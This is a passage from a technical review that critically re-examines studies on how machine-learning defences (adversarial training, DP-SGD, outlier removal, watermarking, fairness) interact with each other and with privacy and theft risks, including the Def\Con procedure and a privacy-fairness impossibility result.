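The one large increase, on LFW at a budget of 0.10, probably comes from a failed model. The victim and its copy were both only 66% accurate, and robust accuracy was 60%, higher than the 46% at the smaller budget of 0.05. A model that gives nearly every photograph the same label would produce these results, because it is hard to fool and very easy to copy. The attribute inference experiment used the same dataset, defence and budget, but its model had 81% accuracy and 19% robust accuracy, so training at this budget seems to be unstable.

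Waheed and colleagues also report that adversarial training lowers correct fidelity on the harder datasets. This mostly repeats the fact that the victim became less accurate. Comparing correct fidelity between the two experiments is also misleading, because the adversarial training figures use the conditional form and the outlier removal figures use the joint form. Recalculating both forms for LFW, which like the census data is a two-class task, shows how much this matters:

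| LFW model | Joint form | Conditional form | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, outlier removal experiment | ½(81.40 + 80.96 + 94.55 − 100) = 78.46% | 78.46 / 0.9455 = 82.98% | 78.46% |
| Adversarially trained, budget 0.01 | ½(81.04 + 78.73 + 87.91 − 100) = 73.84% | 73.84 / 0.8791 = 84.00% | 84.00% |

Adversarial training raised correct fidelity by 1.0 point in the conditional form and lowered it by 4.6 points in the joint form. Comparing the published figures directly gives a rise of 5.5 points, enough to count under the five-point rule. The exact formula doesn't hold for the ten-class datasets, but their adversarial training figures are also too high to be the joint form. On FMNIST, for example, one published value is 88.3%, but one of the two models is only 84.8% accurate, so they can't both be right on 88.3% of images.

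### Outlier removal and model theft

The last experiment tested whether outlier removal makes a model easier to steal. Waheed and colleagues discarded 10% to 40% of the training records, retrained the model and stole it again:

| Dataset | Victim's accuracy, 0% → 40% removed | Fidelity, 0% → 40% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Census | 84.6% → 77.6% | 99.1% → 99.0% |
| LFW | 81.4% → 78.3% | 94.6% → 93.5% |
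| FMNIST | 83.5% → 75.2% | 92.9% → 88.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.7% → 70.5% | 86.5% → 83.6% |

This experiment has the undefended baseline that the adversarial training experiment lacks, and it supports the paper's conclusion that outlier removal has little effect on theft. Fidelity fell slightly on three datasets and stayed the same on the census data. The 4-point fall on FMNIST is more than four times its standard error, so it's probably real, though too small to count under the paper's rule.

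The experiment may not have tested a working defence. The training data contained no poisoned records, so nobody checked whether removing outliers would have stopped an attack. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell by 8 points after only 10% of records were removed, which is surprising for a method that should discard the least useful ones. Waheed and colleagues state that the method removes the records with the lowest influence, but they explain the fall in accuracy by saying that it identifies those with the highest. If the code removed the most valuable records, the results would not measure the effect of outlier removal.

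Two controls would help: planting a backdoor before the removal, to test whether the defence works, and discarding the same number of records at random, to measure how much of the change comes from having less training data.

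## Predicting side effects from overfitting and memorization

Measuring one side effect properly can take dozens of training runs, and a table of seven defences and eight risks contains 48 side effects. Duddu and colleagues propose a way to predict the direction of a side effect before running any attacks. They conjecture that a defence changes how much a model overfits or memorizes, and that attacks on other risks exploit this change.

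### Separating overfitting from memorization

Duddu and colleagues show how a model can overfit without memorizing, or memorize without overfitting, by training a small network on artificial data with two classes and adding noise to different parts of the data:

| | No noise in test data | Noise in test data |
|---|---|---|
| No noise in training data | Neither | Overfitting only |
| Noise in training data | Memorization only | Both |

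Without noise, the two classes are far apart. Leaving out any one training record barely moves the decision boundary, so the model memorizes nothing. Noise in the test data pushes some test records across the boundary, which lowers test accuracy but doesn't make any training record more influential. Noise in the training data brings the classes closer together, so the model's label for a record near the boundary can depend on whether that record was in the training set. If the test data are still easy to separate, this memorization can occur without a gap between training and test accuracy.

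The survey expects real datasets to produce both overfitting and memorization at once, and considers only that case from then on. The distinction still matters to a developer choosing a remedy. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) cites an earlier study which found that memorization begins early in training and that neither dropout nor stopping training early prevents it. However, that study did not search for the best settings, and another found that measures against overfitting can balance privacy and utility better than differential privacy.

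### Eight factors

The framework uses eight factors that influence overfitting, memorization or both. Some describe the data. A larger dataset reduces overfitting because a new input is more likely to resemble one the model has already seen. A long tail, meaning many classes with only a few records each, increases memorization. When each record has more attributes, the model memorizes each attribute less.

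A model can rely on stable attributes, which still predict the label when the data source changes, or on spurious ones, which don't. In photographs of cows, for example, the animal's shape is stable and the grass behind it is spurious. A model that prioritizes stable attributes generalizes better and memorizes less. It is hard to measure how much a model prioritizes them because nobody knows which attributes are truly stable.

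Other factors describe the result of training. If the loss surface is rough, training can produce a solution fitted to a few difficult records. Distinguishability is how much the model's outputs or internal activations differ between datasets (such as members and non-members), between demographic groups, or between models. Distance to the decision boundary matters because memorized records tend to lie close to it. Capacity is the number of parameters, and a large network can memorize individual records without widening the gap between training and test accuracy.

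Duddu and colleagues searched the literature for links between these factors and each defence or risk. In the table, ↑ means the two rise together, and ↓ means one falls as the other rises.

| Factor | Defences | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset size | Adversarial training ↑ | Membership inference ↓ |
| Tail length | Outlier removal ↑, watermarking ↑, adversarial training ↓, DP-SGD ↓ | All except model ownership ↑ |
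| Number of attributes | Explanations ↓ | Data reconstruction ↓ |
| Priority of stable attributes | Adversarial training ↑, DP-SGD ↑, group fairness ↑ | Membership inference ↓, attribute inference ↓, distribution inference ↑ |
| Smoothness of the loss | Adversarial training ↑, DP-SGD ↓ | Evasion ↓ |
| Distinguishability between datasets | Adversarial training ↑, explanations ↑, DP-SGD ↓ | Membership inference ↑, data reconstruction ↑, distribution inference ↑ |
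| Distinguishability between groups | Explanations ↑, group fairness ↓ | Attribute inference ↑, data reconstruction ↑, discrimination ↑ |
| Distinguishability between models | Watermarking ↓, fingerprinting ↓ | None |
| Distance to the boundary | Adversarial training ↑, DP-SGD ↓, group fairness ↓, fingerprinting ↓ | Evasion ↓, membership inference ↓ |
| Capacity | Adversarial training ↑, watermarking ↑, DP-SGD ↓ | Poisoning ↑, membership inference ↑, distribution inference ↑, model ownership ↓ |

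The arrows beside the defences have different meanings. Adversarial training makes the loss smoother, so its arrow for smoothness describes an effect of the defence. Its arrow for capacity means only that adversarial training works better on large networks, not that it enlarges them. Capacity can't explain any difference between two networks of the same size, one with the defence and one without.

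The two readings give opposite predictions for outlier removal. Its arrow for tail length points up because outliers are easier to detect in data with a long tail. But removing them shortens the tail, and an arrow for that effect would point down, predicting less membership inference instead of the reported increase. The survey attributes the increase to the retrained model memorizing other records once the most exposed ones are gone.

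### From arrows to a prediction

The guideline has four steps:

1. List the factors that have an arrow for both the defence and the risk.
2. For each shared factor, compare the two arrows. If they point the same way, the factor suggests that the defence raises the risk. If they point in opposite directions, it suggests that the defence lowers the risk.
3. If all the shared factors agree, adopt their answer. If they disagree, use expert knowledge to pick the dominant factor and follow that.
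4. Run the attack, and vary the other factors to see whether they change the result.

Writing +1 for an upward arrow and −1 for a downward one, the second step multiplies the arrow of defence d by the arrow of risk r:

$$s_f = a_d(f)\cdot a_r(f)$$

A result of +1 for factor f means that the risk should rise, and −1 that it should fall.

Duddu and colleagues usually treat smoothness, distinguishability and distance to the decision boundary as the dominant factors, because a defence changes these while the other factors stay constant in a comparison. Most inference attacks depend on distinguishability, while evasion and poisoning depend on smoothness and distance to the boundary.

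Adversarial training and membership inference show how much a prediction can depend on this choice. Of the six factors they share, four suggest that adversarial training lowers the risk of membership inference: dataset size, tail length, stable attributes and distance to the boundary. The other two, distinguishability and capacity, suggest that it raises the risk, which is what Song and colleagues found. The guideline gives the right answer because distinguishability overrides the other factors, including distance to the boundary, which is also on the list of dominant factors.

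That choice is reasonable, since membership inference works by telling members from non-members. But for the same reason, distinguishability between members and non-members is almost the same thing as the risk. Someone who knows that adversarial training increases distinguishability therefore almost knows already that it increases the risk.

### Group fairness and data reconstruction

Duddu and colleagues tested the guideline on two of the 14 pairs for which they had found no study, choosing two they already had convenient code for.

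One prediction concerned how group fairness affects data reconstruction. Group fairness makes groups harder to distinguish, and reconstruction exploits the differences between them, so fairness should lower the risk of reconstruction. Reconstruction also gets harder with more attributes, whether or not the model is fair, so the benefit should show only when there are few attributes.

They trained income classifiers on 15,470 census records, with and without adversarial debiasing. The attacker sees only the model's output for an unknown person and tries to recover that person's attributes. To do this, the attacker takes 7,735 other records, runs them through an exact copy of the model, and trains a second network to turn the outputs back into inputs. The average results over ten runs were as follows, where a higher reconstruction loss means a less successful attack:

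| Measurement | Ordinary model | Fair model |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy, 10 attributes | 84.4% | 78.0% |
| p%-rule, race | 46.5% | 93.7% |
| p%-rule, sex | 29.7% | 90.5% |
| Reconstruction loss, 10 attributes | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Reconstruction loss, 20 attributes | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Reconstruction loss, 30 attributes | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Both predictions came true. The difference at 10 attributes is also much larger than the published uncertainties of 0.01 and 0.02.

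It is less clear that the predicted mechanism caused this result. The fair model was 6 points less accurate, and a less accurate model's output may carry less information about the person. Duddu and colleagues reply that the fair models' accuracy hardly varied with the number of attributes, but this compares fair models only with one another. At 20 and 30 attributes, the fair models were also 4 to 5 points less accurate than the ordinary ones, yet the attack's loss was the same, which is better evidence for their view. However, the attack's loss on the ordinary models was already about as high there as on the fair model, so it may have been unable to rise further. A guess made without the model's output would show how close these losses are to the maximum, but the experiment doesn't include one.

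The attack also doesn't recover training records. Its targets come from the attacker's own data, so the model can't have memorized them. The experiment therefore supports the arrows for distinguishability between groups, but gives little evidence about whether memorization explains them.

### Explanations and distribution inference

The other test was whether explanations reveal the make-up of the training data. Explanations and this risk are both positively linked to the shared factor, distinguishability between datasets, so releasing explanations should raise the risk. Duddu and colleagues also expected more leakage from larger networks and less from data with more attributes.

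The attacker knows that women make up either 50% of the training records or some other share between 10% and 90%, and has to tell which. The attacker trains shadow models on data with each share, collects their explanations, and trains another network to tell the two sets of explanations apart. The explanations came from three methods that score each attribute's influence on a prediction: Integrated Gradients, DeepLift and SmoothGrad. The attack beat random guessing for most shares. Its accuracy at telling 50% from 10% was:

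| Network | Attributes | Integrated Gradients | DeepLift | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,762 parameters | 42 | 47.6% | 49.2% | 53.3% |
| 44,162 parameters | 42 | 53.3% | 50.9% | 62.4% |
| 274,434 parameters | 42 | 62.6% | 67.7% | 70.2% |
| 733,314 parameters | 42 | 69.9% | 73.8% | 74.1% |
| Same hidden layers as the largest | 35 | 50.4% | 59.9% | 56.8% |
| Same hidden layers as the largest | 25 | 66.1% | 73.6% | 59.4% |
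| Same hidden layers as the largest | 15 | 81.1% | 78.7% | 65.4% |

The capacity results are the survey's best evidence that overfitting alone doesn't fully explain side effects. All four networks were about 82% accurate on test data and close to perfect on training data, so they overfitted about equally. Leakage still rose with capacity, from roughly chance to between 70% and 74%. This fits the idea that larger networks memorize more, although the experiment doesn't measure memorization directly.

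The results for attributes are less consistent. Leakage grows as the number of attributes falls from 35 to 15, as predicted. But the largest network leaks 14 to 19 points more with all 42 attributes than with 35, contrary to the prediction. The selection step may be responsible, because it changes which attributes remain as well as how many.

The comparison with random guessing also leaves open the main question, which is whether publishing explanations increases the risk for a model that already publishes its predictions. If an attacker could reach 75% using the predictions alone, the explanations might add nothing, and the experiment would give the same result. Duddu and colleagues say they wanted to find out whether explanations leak, not whether they improve on the best existing attack, and the experiment does answer that.

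The two arrows behind this prediction also describe partly different things, although the framework puts them under the same factor. The arrow for explanations comes from evidence that explanations differ between members and non-members, while the arrow for distribution inference concerns models trained on datasets with different proportions.

### Agreement with the surveyed evidence

The survey reports that the guideline agrees with the published evidence in most cases. Applying the guideline's steps to the 27 side effects with direct evidence gives a more exact figure. In this count, smoothness, distinguishability and distance override the other factors, and distinguishability takes priority for inference attacks.

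| Reported side effect | Correct prediction | Wrong prediction | No prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk rises (22 pairs) | 13 | 4 | 5 |
| Risk falls (5 pairs) | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The guideline gives a prediction for 22 pairs and is right for 16 of them. Always predicting that the risk rises would be right for 17. However, the guideline correctly predicts three of the five reductions, all of which the constant prediction would miss, so the guideline is still somewhat informative.

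Duddu and colleagues acknowledge 10 of the 11 failures. They attribute most of these to having too few factors for poisoning, model theft and outlier removal. For adversarial training and DP-SGD, the guideline wrongly predicts less discrimination because tail length describes rare classes, and a rare class may be unrelated to a minority group.

The survey's list does not include the remaining failed prediction, which concerns group fairness and distribution inference. The factor they share, stable attributes, suggests that group fairness should raise the risk of distribution inference, but the survey reports that it lowers it. The evidence comes from a study that over- or undersampled the training data, which made distribution inference harder but widened the disparity between groups. A fairness method that narrowed the disparity might still raise the risk.

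Even 16 out of 22 overstates how well the guideline predicts, because the arrows and the results they are checked against come from the same literature. For group fairness and attribute inference, the survey cites Aalmoes and colleagues for both arrows and the result. One study of DP-SGD is the source of both arrows for distance to the boundary and of part of the evidence that DP-SGD makes evasion easier. A fair test needs side effects that were not used to build the table.

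### Evidence from outside the table

A few such results exist, including the measurements that Waheed and colleagues made with Amulet:

| Defence and risk | Guideline | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training and attribute inference | Falls | Inconclusive, with a slight rise on census data |
| Outlier removal and model theft | No prediction | Little or no effect |
| Adversarial training and model theft | Falls | Rises in the surveyed study, unclear with Amulet |
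| DP-SGD and model theft | Rises | Rises on CelebA |
| DP-SGD and poisoning | Falls | Falls on Llama with few poisoned records, no effect with many |

Adversarial training and attribute inference share two factors, tail length and stable attributes, and both suggest that adversarial training lowers the risk of attribute inference. Duddu and colleagues don't predict a fall, because they expect distinguishability between groups to outweigh both factors and don't know how adversarial training changes it. They predict only that the risk rises if the model's outputs become easier to tell apart by group. Checking that condition takes about as much work as measuring the risk. For example, if the attacker sees only yes-or-no decisions, the demographic parity gap already determines the attack's best possible accuracy.

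The guideline makes no prediction for outlier removal and model theft, because they share no factor. This does not count as a correct prediction of no effect, since explanations and evasion share no factor either, and explanations reportedly make evasion easier. The guideline also makes no prediction for seven of the 14 unexplored pairs, and five of those seven involve fingerprinting.

The only factor that adversarial training shares with model theft is capacity. Adversarial training works better on large networks, which are harder to copy, so it should make theft harder. The study in the survey found that it made theft easier. Duddu and colleagues suggest that a robust model gives the same answer for nearby inputs, so a thief needs fewer queries. This explanation is plausible, but it isn't one of the eight factors. The measurement with Amulet can't show whether adversarial training makes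 theft easier or harder, because it doesn't include a stolen copy of an undefended model for comparison.

The guideline also uses capacity to predict how DP-SGD affects model theft. Its prediction matches the results of Liu and colleagues, who found that stolen copies of CelebA models were more faithful when the original models were trained with DP-SGD. But they used the same network design with and without DP-SGD, so capacity can't explain the difference. Reduced overfitting is probably a better explanation, since models that overfit are harder to copy.

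DP-SGD and poisoning expose a limit of any single arrow, which can't express that the protection runs out as the attacker poisons more records.

### Correlation, cause and completeness

Duddu and colleagues state that their framework describes correlations and not causes. This weakens the second step of the guideline, because two correlations don't always combine into a third. If a defence's strength has correlation ρ_df with a factor, and the factor has correlation ρ_fr with a risk, then the correlation between defence and risk can be as low as

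$$\rho_{dr}\;\ge\;\rho_{df}\,\rho_{fr}-\sqrt{(1-\rho_{df}^2)(1-\rho_{fr}^2)}$$

If both correlations are 0.8, the correlation between the defence and the risk is at least 0.28, so the two must rise together. If both are 0.6, it could be as low as −0.28, so the risk could fall as the defence gets stronger. The table's arrows show only the direction of each correlation, so readers can't tell which case applies.

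The same problem affects the survey's suggestion that developers reduce side effects by adjusting the factors, for example by augmenting the data, balancing the classes or pruning the network. If a factor accompanies a risk without causing it, adjusting the factor may not reduce that risk.

Duddu and colleagues say that overfitting and memorization are sufficient to explain every interaction in their survey, but they leave open whether other causes exist. Researchers can add new causes and factors to the framework in the same way as the present ones. This flexibility helps organise research, but it also makes the framework hard to refute, because it will fit any result if researchers can add a factor after every surprise.

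The research group's own publications differ on how far developers should rely on the guideline. Aalto University (2024) presented the two experiments as evidence that the guideline predicts side effects effectively, and in 2026 it still described such predictions as a way to avoid expensive measurements. Waheed and colleagues, who include two of the survey's three researchers, conclude that side effects vary so much with the dataset, model and settings that direct measurement is essential. The evidence so far favours measurement, and the guideline is more useful for deciding which pairs to test and what to vary, such as the number of attributes or the size of the network.

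Other groups have studied related questions without applying the guideline. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) cites the survey but measures how combined defences affect one another. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) measures side effects in language models. One of the defences it tests is direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers to make it safer. This defence raised one privacy risk by 28% in a Llama model with one billion parameters and lowered it by 9% in one with eight billion. Capacity might explain the reversal, but the framework gives no size at which an effect should change direction. The risk may also have little to do with memorization, since it is measured by how far the model's judgements about privacy differ from people's.

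Meng and colleagues also tested a possible cause by intervening on it. They looked for neurons that affect a defence's target risk and another risk in opposite directions, then froze those neurons' parameters while training the defence. Across five selected cases, freezing them offset between 35% and 196% of the increase in the other risk, and each defence still met its own target. An offset above 100% means the other risk ended up lower than before the defence. Five selected cases can't show how common this mechanism is, but an intervention is stronger evidence of a cause than matching directions of change.

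Researchers could test three more of the guideline's predictions with the attacks and defences already in Amulet. Outlier removal should make data reconstruction and distribution inference easier, and watermarking should make evasion easier. These predictions depend only on tail length, so an evaluator could discard records from some classes to lengthen the tail and see whether each side effect grows as the framework implies.

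## When two or more defences are applied together

A developer may want a model that protects its training records and also carries proof of who owns it, which requires both defences to work on the same model. In *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, Szyller and Asokan (2022) tested whether such defences work together by combining three ways of proving ownership with adversarial training and with DP-SGD.

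### Proof of ownership under other defences

One of the three is a backdoor watermark made of 100 randomly labelled images from an unrelated dataset, such as traffic signs for a model that classifies animals and vehicles. Another is radioactive data, which marks a dataset instead of a model by slightly altering 10% of the training images. A model trained on the altered images has a lower loss on them than on the originals. The last is dataset inference, a fingerprint based on how far the training images lie from the decision boundary. A statistical test compares these distances in the suspect model with those in the owner's.

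Szyller and Asokan trained over 1,000 models on MNIST, FMNIST and CIFAR-10, with ten runs for each pair and a privacy budget of 3. They set limits on how much each defence may lose compared with using it alone: 10 percentage points for clean or robust accuracy and 30 points for watermark accuracy. For radioactive data, the difference in loss must stay above 0.01, and for dataset inference the p-value must stay below 0.001. The changes from one defence to two were:

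| Pair | Measurement | MNIST | FMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor watermark, DP-SGD | Watermark accuracy | 97% → 36% | 99% → 30% | 97% → 12% |
| Radioactive data, DP-SGD | Loss difference | 0.284 → 0.091 | 0.191 → 0.11 | 0.202 → 0.19 |
| Backdoor watermark, adversarial training | Watermark accuracy | 97% → 99% | 99% → 99% | 97% → 97% |
| Backdoor watermark, adversarial training | Robust accuracy | 95% → 88% | 69% → 51% | 82% → 65% |
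| Radioactive data, adversarial training | Loss difference | 0.284 → 0.001 | 0.191 → 0.000 | 0.202 → 0.003 |

Dataset inference worked with both other defences, so three of the six pairs conflict.

DP-SGD damages the backdoor watermark because nothing else in the training data supports a random label on a traffic sign. The model has to memorize each of the 100 images, which requires large gradients that DP-SGD clips before adding noise. Radioactive data survives because thousands of altered images push the model in the same direction. The Llama backdoor likewise survived DP-SGD only when the attacker poisoned many records.

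The watermark is lost because of how DP-SGD meets the privacy guarantee, since the guarantee itself would allow the watermark to survive. An unmarked model gives a watermark image its randomly assigned label 10% of the time by chance. At a privacy budget of 3, the guarantee still allows training on the image to raise this to about 95% (1 − 0.9/e³, neglecting δ).

A watermark accuracy of 36% may also be enough to prove ownership. If there are m classes and n watermark images, the chance that an innocent model returns at least k of the random labels is

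$$p=\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\left(\frac{1}{m}\right)^{i}\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)^{n-i}$$

With 100 images and ten classes, the probability of getting at least 36 matches by chance is about 3 in a trillion, and for 30 matches it is about 1 in 40 million. For 12 matches it is 30%, so only the CIFAR-10 watermark has disappeared. The others are weaker, and a thief might remove them by modifying the model further, but they count as conflicts under the 30-point limit even though the owner still has strong evidence.

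When adversarial training is combined with watermarking, the watermark survives but the model becomes easier to fool. Szyller and Asokan found this surprising, and suggest that the watermark images end up close to ordinary images inside the network, where their random labels give an attacker nearby errors to aim for. The size of the effect is uncertain because their evasion attack was probably weak. They report 82% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 10/255, while the best model on RobustBench has 73.71% at the smaller budget of 8/255. Radioactive data fails when combined with adversarial training, which alters every image in much the same way as the radioactive marks do, because both resemble the changes made by an evasion attack.

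Szyller and Asokan tested whether different settings could resolve the conflicts. Raising the privacy budget left watermark accuracy below 50%. A smaller perturbation budget resolved the conflict on FMNIST, but left the model with little protection against larger perturbations. They then trained on the watermark images separately, without DP-SGD. Watermark accuracy returned to 97% on MNIST and 99% on FMNIST, and reached 67% on CIFAR-10. The same approach barely helped with adversarial training.

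The separately watermarked models should still guarantee privacy for the private records if the watermark images are unrelated to those records, although this has been questioned. An update on the watermark images uses only those images and the current parameters, which DP-SGD has already protected. The watermark images lose protection, but traffic signs from a public dataset don't need it.

Dataset inference did not conflict with any of the defences it was combined with, but it can wrongly flag an independently trained model as stolen. Szyller and Asokan split CIFAR-10 into two halves and trained a model on each. The test flagged the second model as stolen from the first, with a p-value of 10⁻¹², although the two had no training images in common. The same false accusation could arise between two companies that buy similar data from one vendor.

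These conflicts can also arise between organisations. If a data vendor uses radioactive data and its customer uses adversarial training, the customer may erase the vendor's mark without knowing it was there.

### Rewriting the objective or separating the stages

In *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, Duddu and colleagues describe two general ways to combine defences. One is to train for both defences jointly by including them in the same training objective. For example, the developer can add a fairness penalty λF to the adversarial training loss, where F measures the disparity between groups and λ sets the penalty's weight. This lets the developer balance the two aims, but someone has to design and tune a new objective for each combination. Joint training also can't include most fingerprints and explanations, because they act on a finished model. Amulet doesn't support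 joint training.

The alternative is to leave the defences unchanged and use at most one at each stage (before, during and after training). This approach, called stage placement, assumes that defences conflict when applied at the same stage but not at different stages.

The stages at which two defences act are not enough to predict whether they will conflict, because the effect of one defence on the other also matters. Backdoor watermarking changes the data before training and DP-SGD acts during training, yet they conflict. Explanations and dataset inference both act after training, yet they work together because neither changes the model.

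### Def\Con as a decision procedure

Duddu and colleagues propose a procedure called Def\Con that looks for two causes of conflict. A later defence may remove a weakness that an earlier one depends on, or it may overwrite the earlier one's changes. The developer lists the two defences in the order they act and answers up to four questions:

1. Do both act in the same stage? If so, go to question 2. Otherwise, go to question 3.
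2. Does the later defence make a global change, meaning one that alters the whole model or every training record? If so, predict a conflict. If it changes only some records or predictions, or nothing at all, predict that the two are compatible.
3. Does the earlier defence rely on a risk, as a watermark relies on a backdoor? If not, predict that the two are compatible.
4. Does the later defence reduce that risk, either by design or as a side effect? If so, predict a conflict. Otherwise, predict that they are compatible.

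When the backdoor watermark is followed by DP-SGD, the two defences act in different stages, so the developer goes to question 3. Def\Con predicts a conflict because the watermark relies on a backdoor and DP-SGD tends to suppress backdoors as a side effect. This prediction matches the measured loss of watermark accuracy.

Suppose the owner instead uses a watermark that acts after training. The prediction service returns a wrong label for 0.2% of queries, and a copy that a thief trains on the answers learns these mistakes too. DP-SGD is now applied first and doesn't rely on any risk, so Def\Con predicts that the two defences are compatible. In tests, stolen copies reproduced 100% of the deliberate mistakes on FMNIST and 79% on UTKFace, compared with 100% and 78% without DP-SGD. The privacy budget stayed the same because changing a private model's answers can't reveal more about its training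 records. The owner gets both protections, but this watermark can't identify a thief who copies the model file.

### How often the predictions are right

Duddu and colleagues first checked Def\Con against eight pairs from earlier studies, then measured 30 new pairs themselves on FMNIST and UTKFace, with five runs each. They count a new pair as compatible if every defence works about as well as it does alone. One worse result on either dataset makes the pair a conflict. Balanced accuracy averages the share of compatible pairs and the share of conflicting pairs that a method predicts correctly:

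| Test | Method | Compatible pairs | Conflicting pairs | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 known pairs | Def\Con | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 90% |
| 8 known pairs | Stage placement | 4 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 40% |
| 30 new pairs | Def\Con | 22 of 22 | 5 of 8 | 81% |
| 30 new pairs, after tuning | Def\Con | 23 of 23 | 5 of 7 | 86% |
| 30 new pairs | Stage placement | 16 of 22 | 0 of 8 | 36% |

Def\Con was right about 27 of the 30 new pairs. Its ordinary accuracy was 90%, but its balanced accuracy was 81% because all three errors were among the eight conflicting pairs. The published 86% is the balanced accuracy after Duddu and colleagues tried other settings for the conflicting pairs. One pair that Def\Con had called compatible became compatible, which raised the number of correct predictions to 28. The same change would raise stage placement to 37%, so the published comparison of 86% with 36%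 uses Def\Con's score after tuning and stage placement's score before it.

Predicting that every pair is compatible would be right for 22 of the 30 pairs, with a balanced accuracy of 50%. Stage placement does worse, so it is easy to beat.

The eight known pairs are also a weak test, because Duddu and colleagues refined Def\Con using earlier studies. One correct prediction, for fairness and differential privacy both added before training, depends on treating the changes as local, although the paper elsewhere lists private and fair synthetic data as global changes. If they were treated as global, the prediction would be wrong and balanced accuracy would fall from 90% to 80%. Def\Con also correctly predicts a conflict between the backdoor watermark and adversarial training, but for the wrong reason. The predicted reason was that adversarial training should suppress the watermark, but Szyller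 and Asokan found that the watermark survived and robustness fell.

The new pairs are a better test but a narrow one, because all five correctly predicted conflicts combine a watermark with a defence against poisoning. In three of them, the watermark accuracy and the backdoor's success rate differ by less than 0.2 percentage points, apparently because the same pattern served as both watermark and backdoor. If so, a conflict was unavoidable, since the owner wants this rate to be high and the defender wants it to be low.

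The experiments also did not test whether a global change overwrites an earlier defence in the same stage. Duddu and colleagues left out the ten pairs in which both defences act during training, and no remaining pair produced a conflict at question 2. The new measurements therefore provide no evidence for one of the two causes behind Def\Con.

The three wrong predictions are informative:

| Pair | Result on its own → together | After tuning |
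|---|---|---|
| Group fairness, dataset inference | p-value on UTKFace: below 0.05 → 0.68 | Still a conflict |
| Adversarial training, pruning | Robust accuracy on FMNIST: 77% → 46% | Still a conflict |
| Data watermark, altered predictions | Watermark accuracy on UTKFace: 78% → 62% | 70%, counted as compatible |

Duddu and colleagues suggest that the fairness penalty moves the decision boundary that dataset inference relies on. Pruning disables a backdoor by removing parameters, some of which may also provide robustness. If so, the later defence damages the earlier one's mechanism even though the earlier one does not rely on a risk. Question 3 does not cover this possibility.

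The results also depend on what "about as well" means, because Duddu and colleagues set no numerical tolerance. In the last row of the table, they accept a watermark accuracy 8 points below the original. They also count adversarial training and explanations as compatible, although the explanation error on FMNIST rose from 0.12 to 0.22, an increase of several times the reported standard deviations. Szyller and Asokan's fixed limits are easier to check, even if the 30-point limit is questionable.

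Def\Con predicts only whether each defence keeps its effect and does not account for the model's accuracy. The evidence comes almost entirely from image classifiers. On census data, Duddu and colleagues could use only four of their 11 defences, which gave two valid pairs, both compatible as predicted. They suggest that the same questions could apply to language models, but did not test any.

### Adding a third defence

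Eleven defences form 55 pairs and 165 groups of three, so measuring every group quickly becomes impractical. Def\Con breaks a larger group into pairs. If several defences share a stage, the developer looks for an order in which no neighbouring pair conflicts. The developer then checks the result against the other stages, and any predicted conflict rules out the whole combination.

Testing defences only in pairs can miss losses that add up. Suppose a watermark is 100% accurate alone, 75% accurate with either of two other defences and 50% accurate with both. If the owner needs at least 60% accuracy, the watermark passes when paired with either defence but fails when all three are combined.

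Duddu and colleagues tested six combinations of three defences and expected all of them to work. Aalto University describes this as the first demonstration that three defences can be combined effectively. Some results support the claim. When adversarial training, explanations and altered predictions were combined, robust accuracy on UTKFace was 39%, compared with 37% for adversarial training alone, and watermark accuracy was 73%, compared with 78%.

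Other results also need checking. On FMNIST, the same three defences gave an explanation error of 0.96, eight times the figure for explanations alone. Two groups of defences that differ only in using fine-tuning or pruning against poisoning have published FMNIST results that are identical to the last digit, so one set was probably copied by mistake. Two other groups of defences have an equalized odds gap of exactly 0.00 in every run. The 10,667 test faces are divided by sex and true label, so one changed decision would typically move a rate by about 0.04 percentage points. Repeated exact ties are therefore unlikely unless the model gives the same answer for every face.

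Even without these problems, the tests could show only that some groups of three defences work. None of the groups tested had a predicted conflict, and the tests included no search for groups that fail even though every pair of defences in them is compatible.

### Group fairness with differential privacy

The Def\Con experiments left out ten pairs of defences, including DP-SGD with a fairness penalty. DP-SGD can reduce accuracy most for groups that are rare in the training data, so a developer has reason to combine it with a fairness penalty. Theorists have asked whether any algorithm can guarantee both privacy and fairness.

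*On the compatibility of privacy and fairness* (Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues, 2019) argued that differential privacy can rule out exactly equal error rates between groups, even for an algorithm that knows the whole population. *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Agarwal) found a gap in the proof. The example's supposedly unfair classifier had a true positive rate of 1 for both groups, so it satisfied the paper's own definition of fairness. Agarwal then proved the stronger result that if an algorithm satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0 and always produces an approximately fair classifier, that classifier must give everyone the same answer.

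The proof first shows that if the algorithm can produce a classifier from one dataset, it can produce the same classifier from any dataset. Suppose the algorithm has a 1% chance of producing some classifier from one dataset, with a privacy budget of 1. Changing one record can lower this chance to no less than 0.37%, and changing a second to no less than 0.14%. The chance never reaches zero, however many records change. Any classifier the algorithm can produce must therefore be fair on every dataset.

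Only a constant classifier is fair on every dataset. Suppose a lender's model rejects one applicant from group 0 and approves one from group 1. In some other population, everyone in group 0 could resemble the rejected applicant and almost all would repay, while everyone in group 1 could resemble the approved applicant and almost all would default. The model would then reject all of group 0 and approve all of group 1, which violates demographic parity and equalized odds by the widest possible margin.

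The theorem requires δ to be zero and the algorithm to be always fair. DP-SGD has a nonzero δ, so an output with a very small probability can become impossible when one record changes, and the first step of the proof fails. A developer might also accept an algorithm that is fair with high probability, and Cummings and colleagues show that private learning is possible under this weaker requirement. Agarwal notes that real populations may be less extreme than the one in the proof.

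A fairness constraint can reduce accuracy even without a privacy requirement. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) proves that for some populations, no classifier with exactly equal true positive rates across groups can be more accurate than a trivial one.

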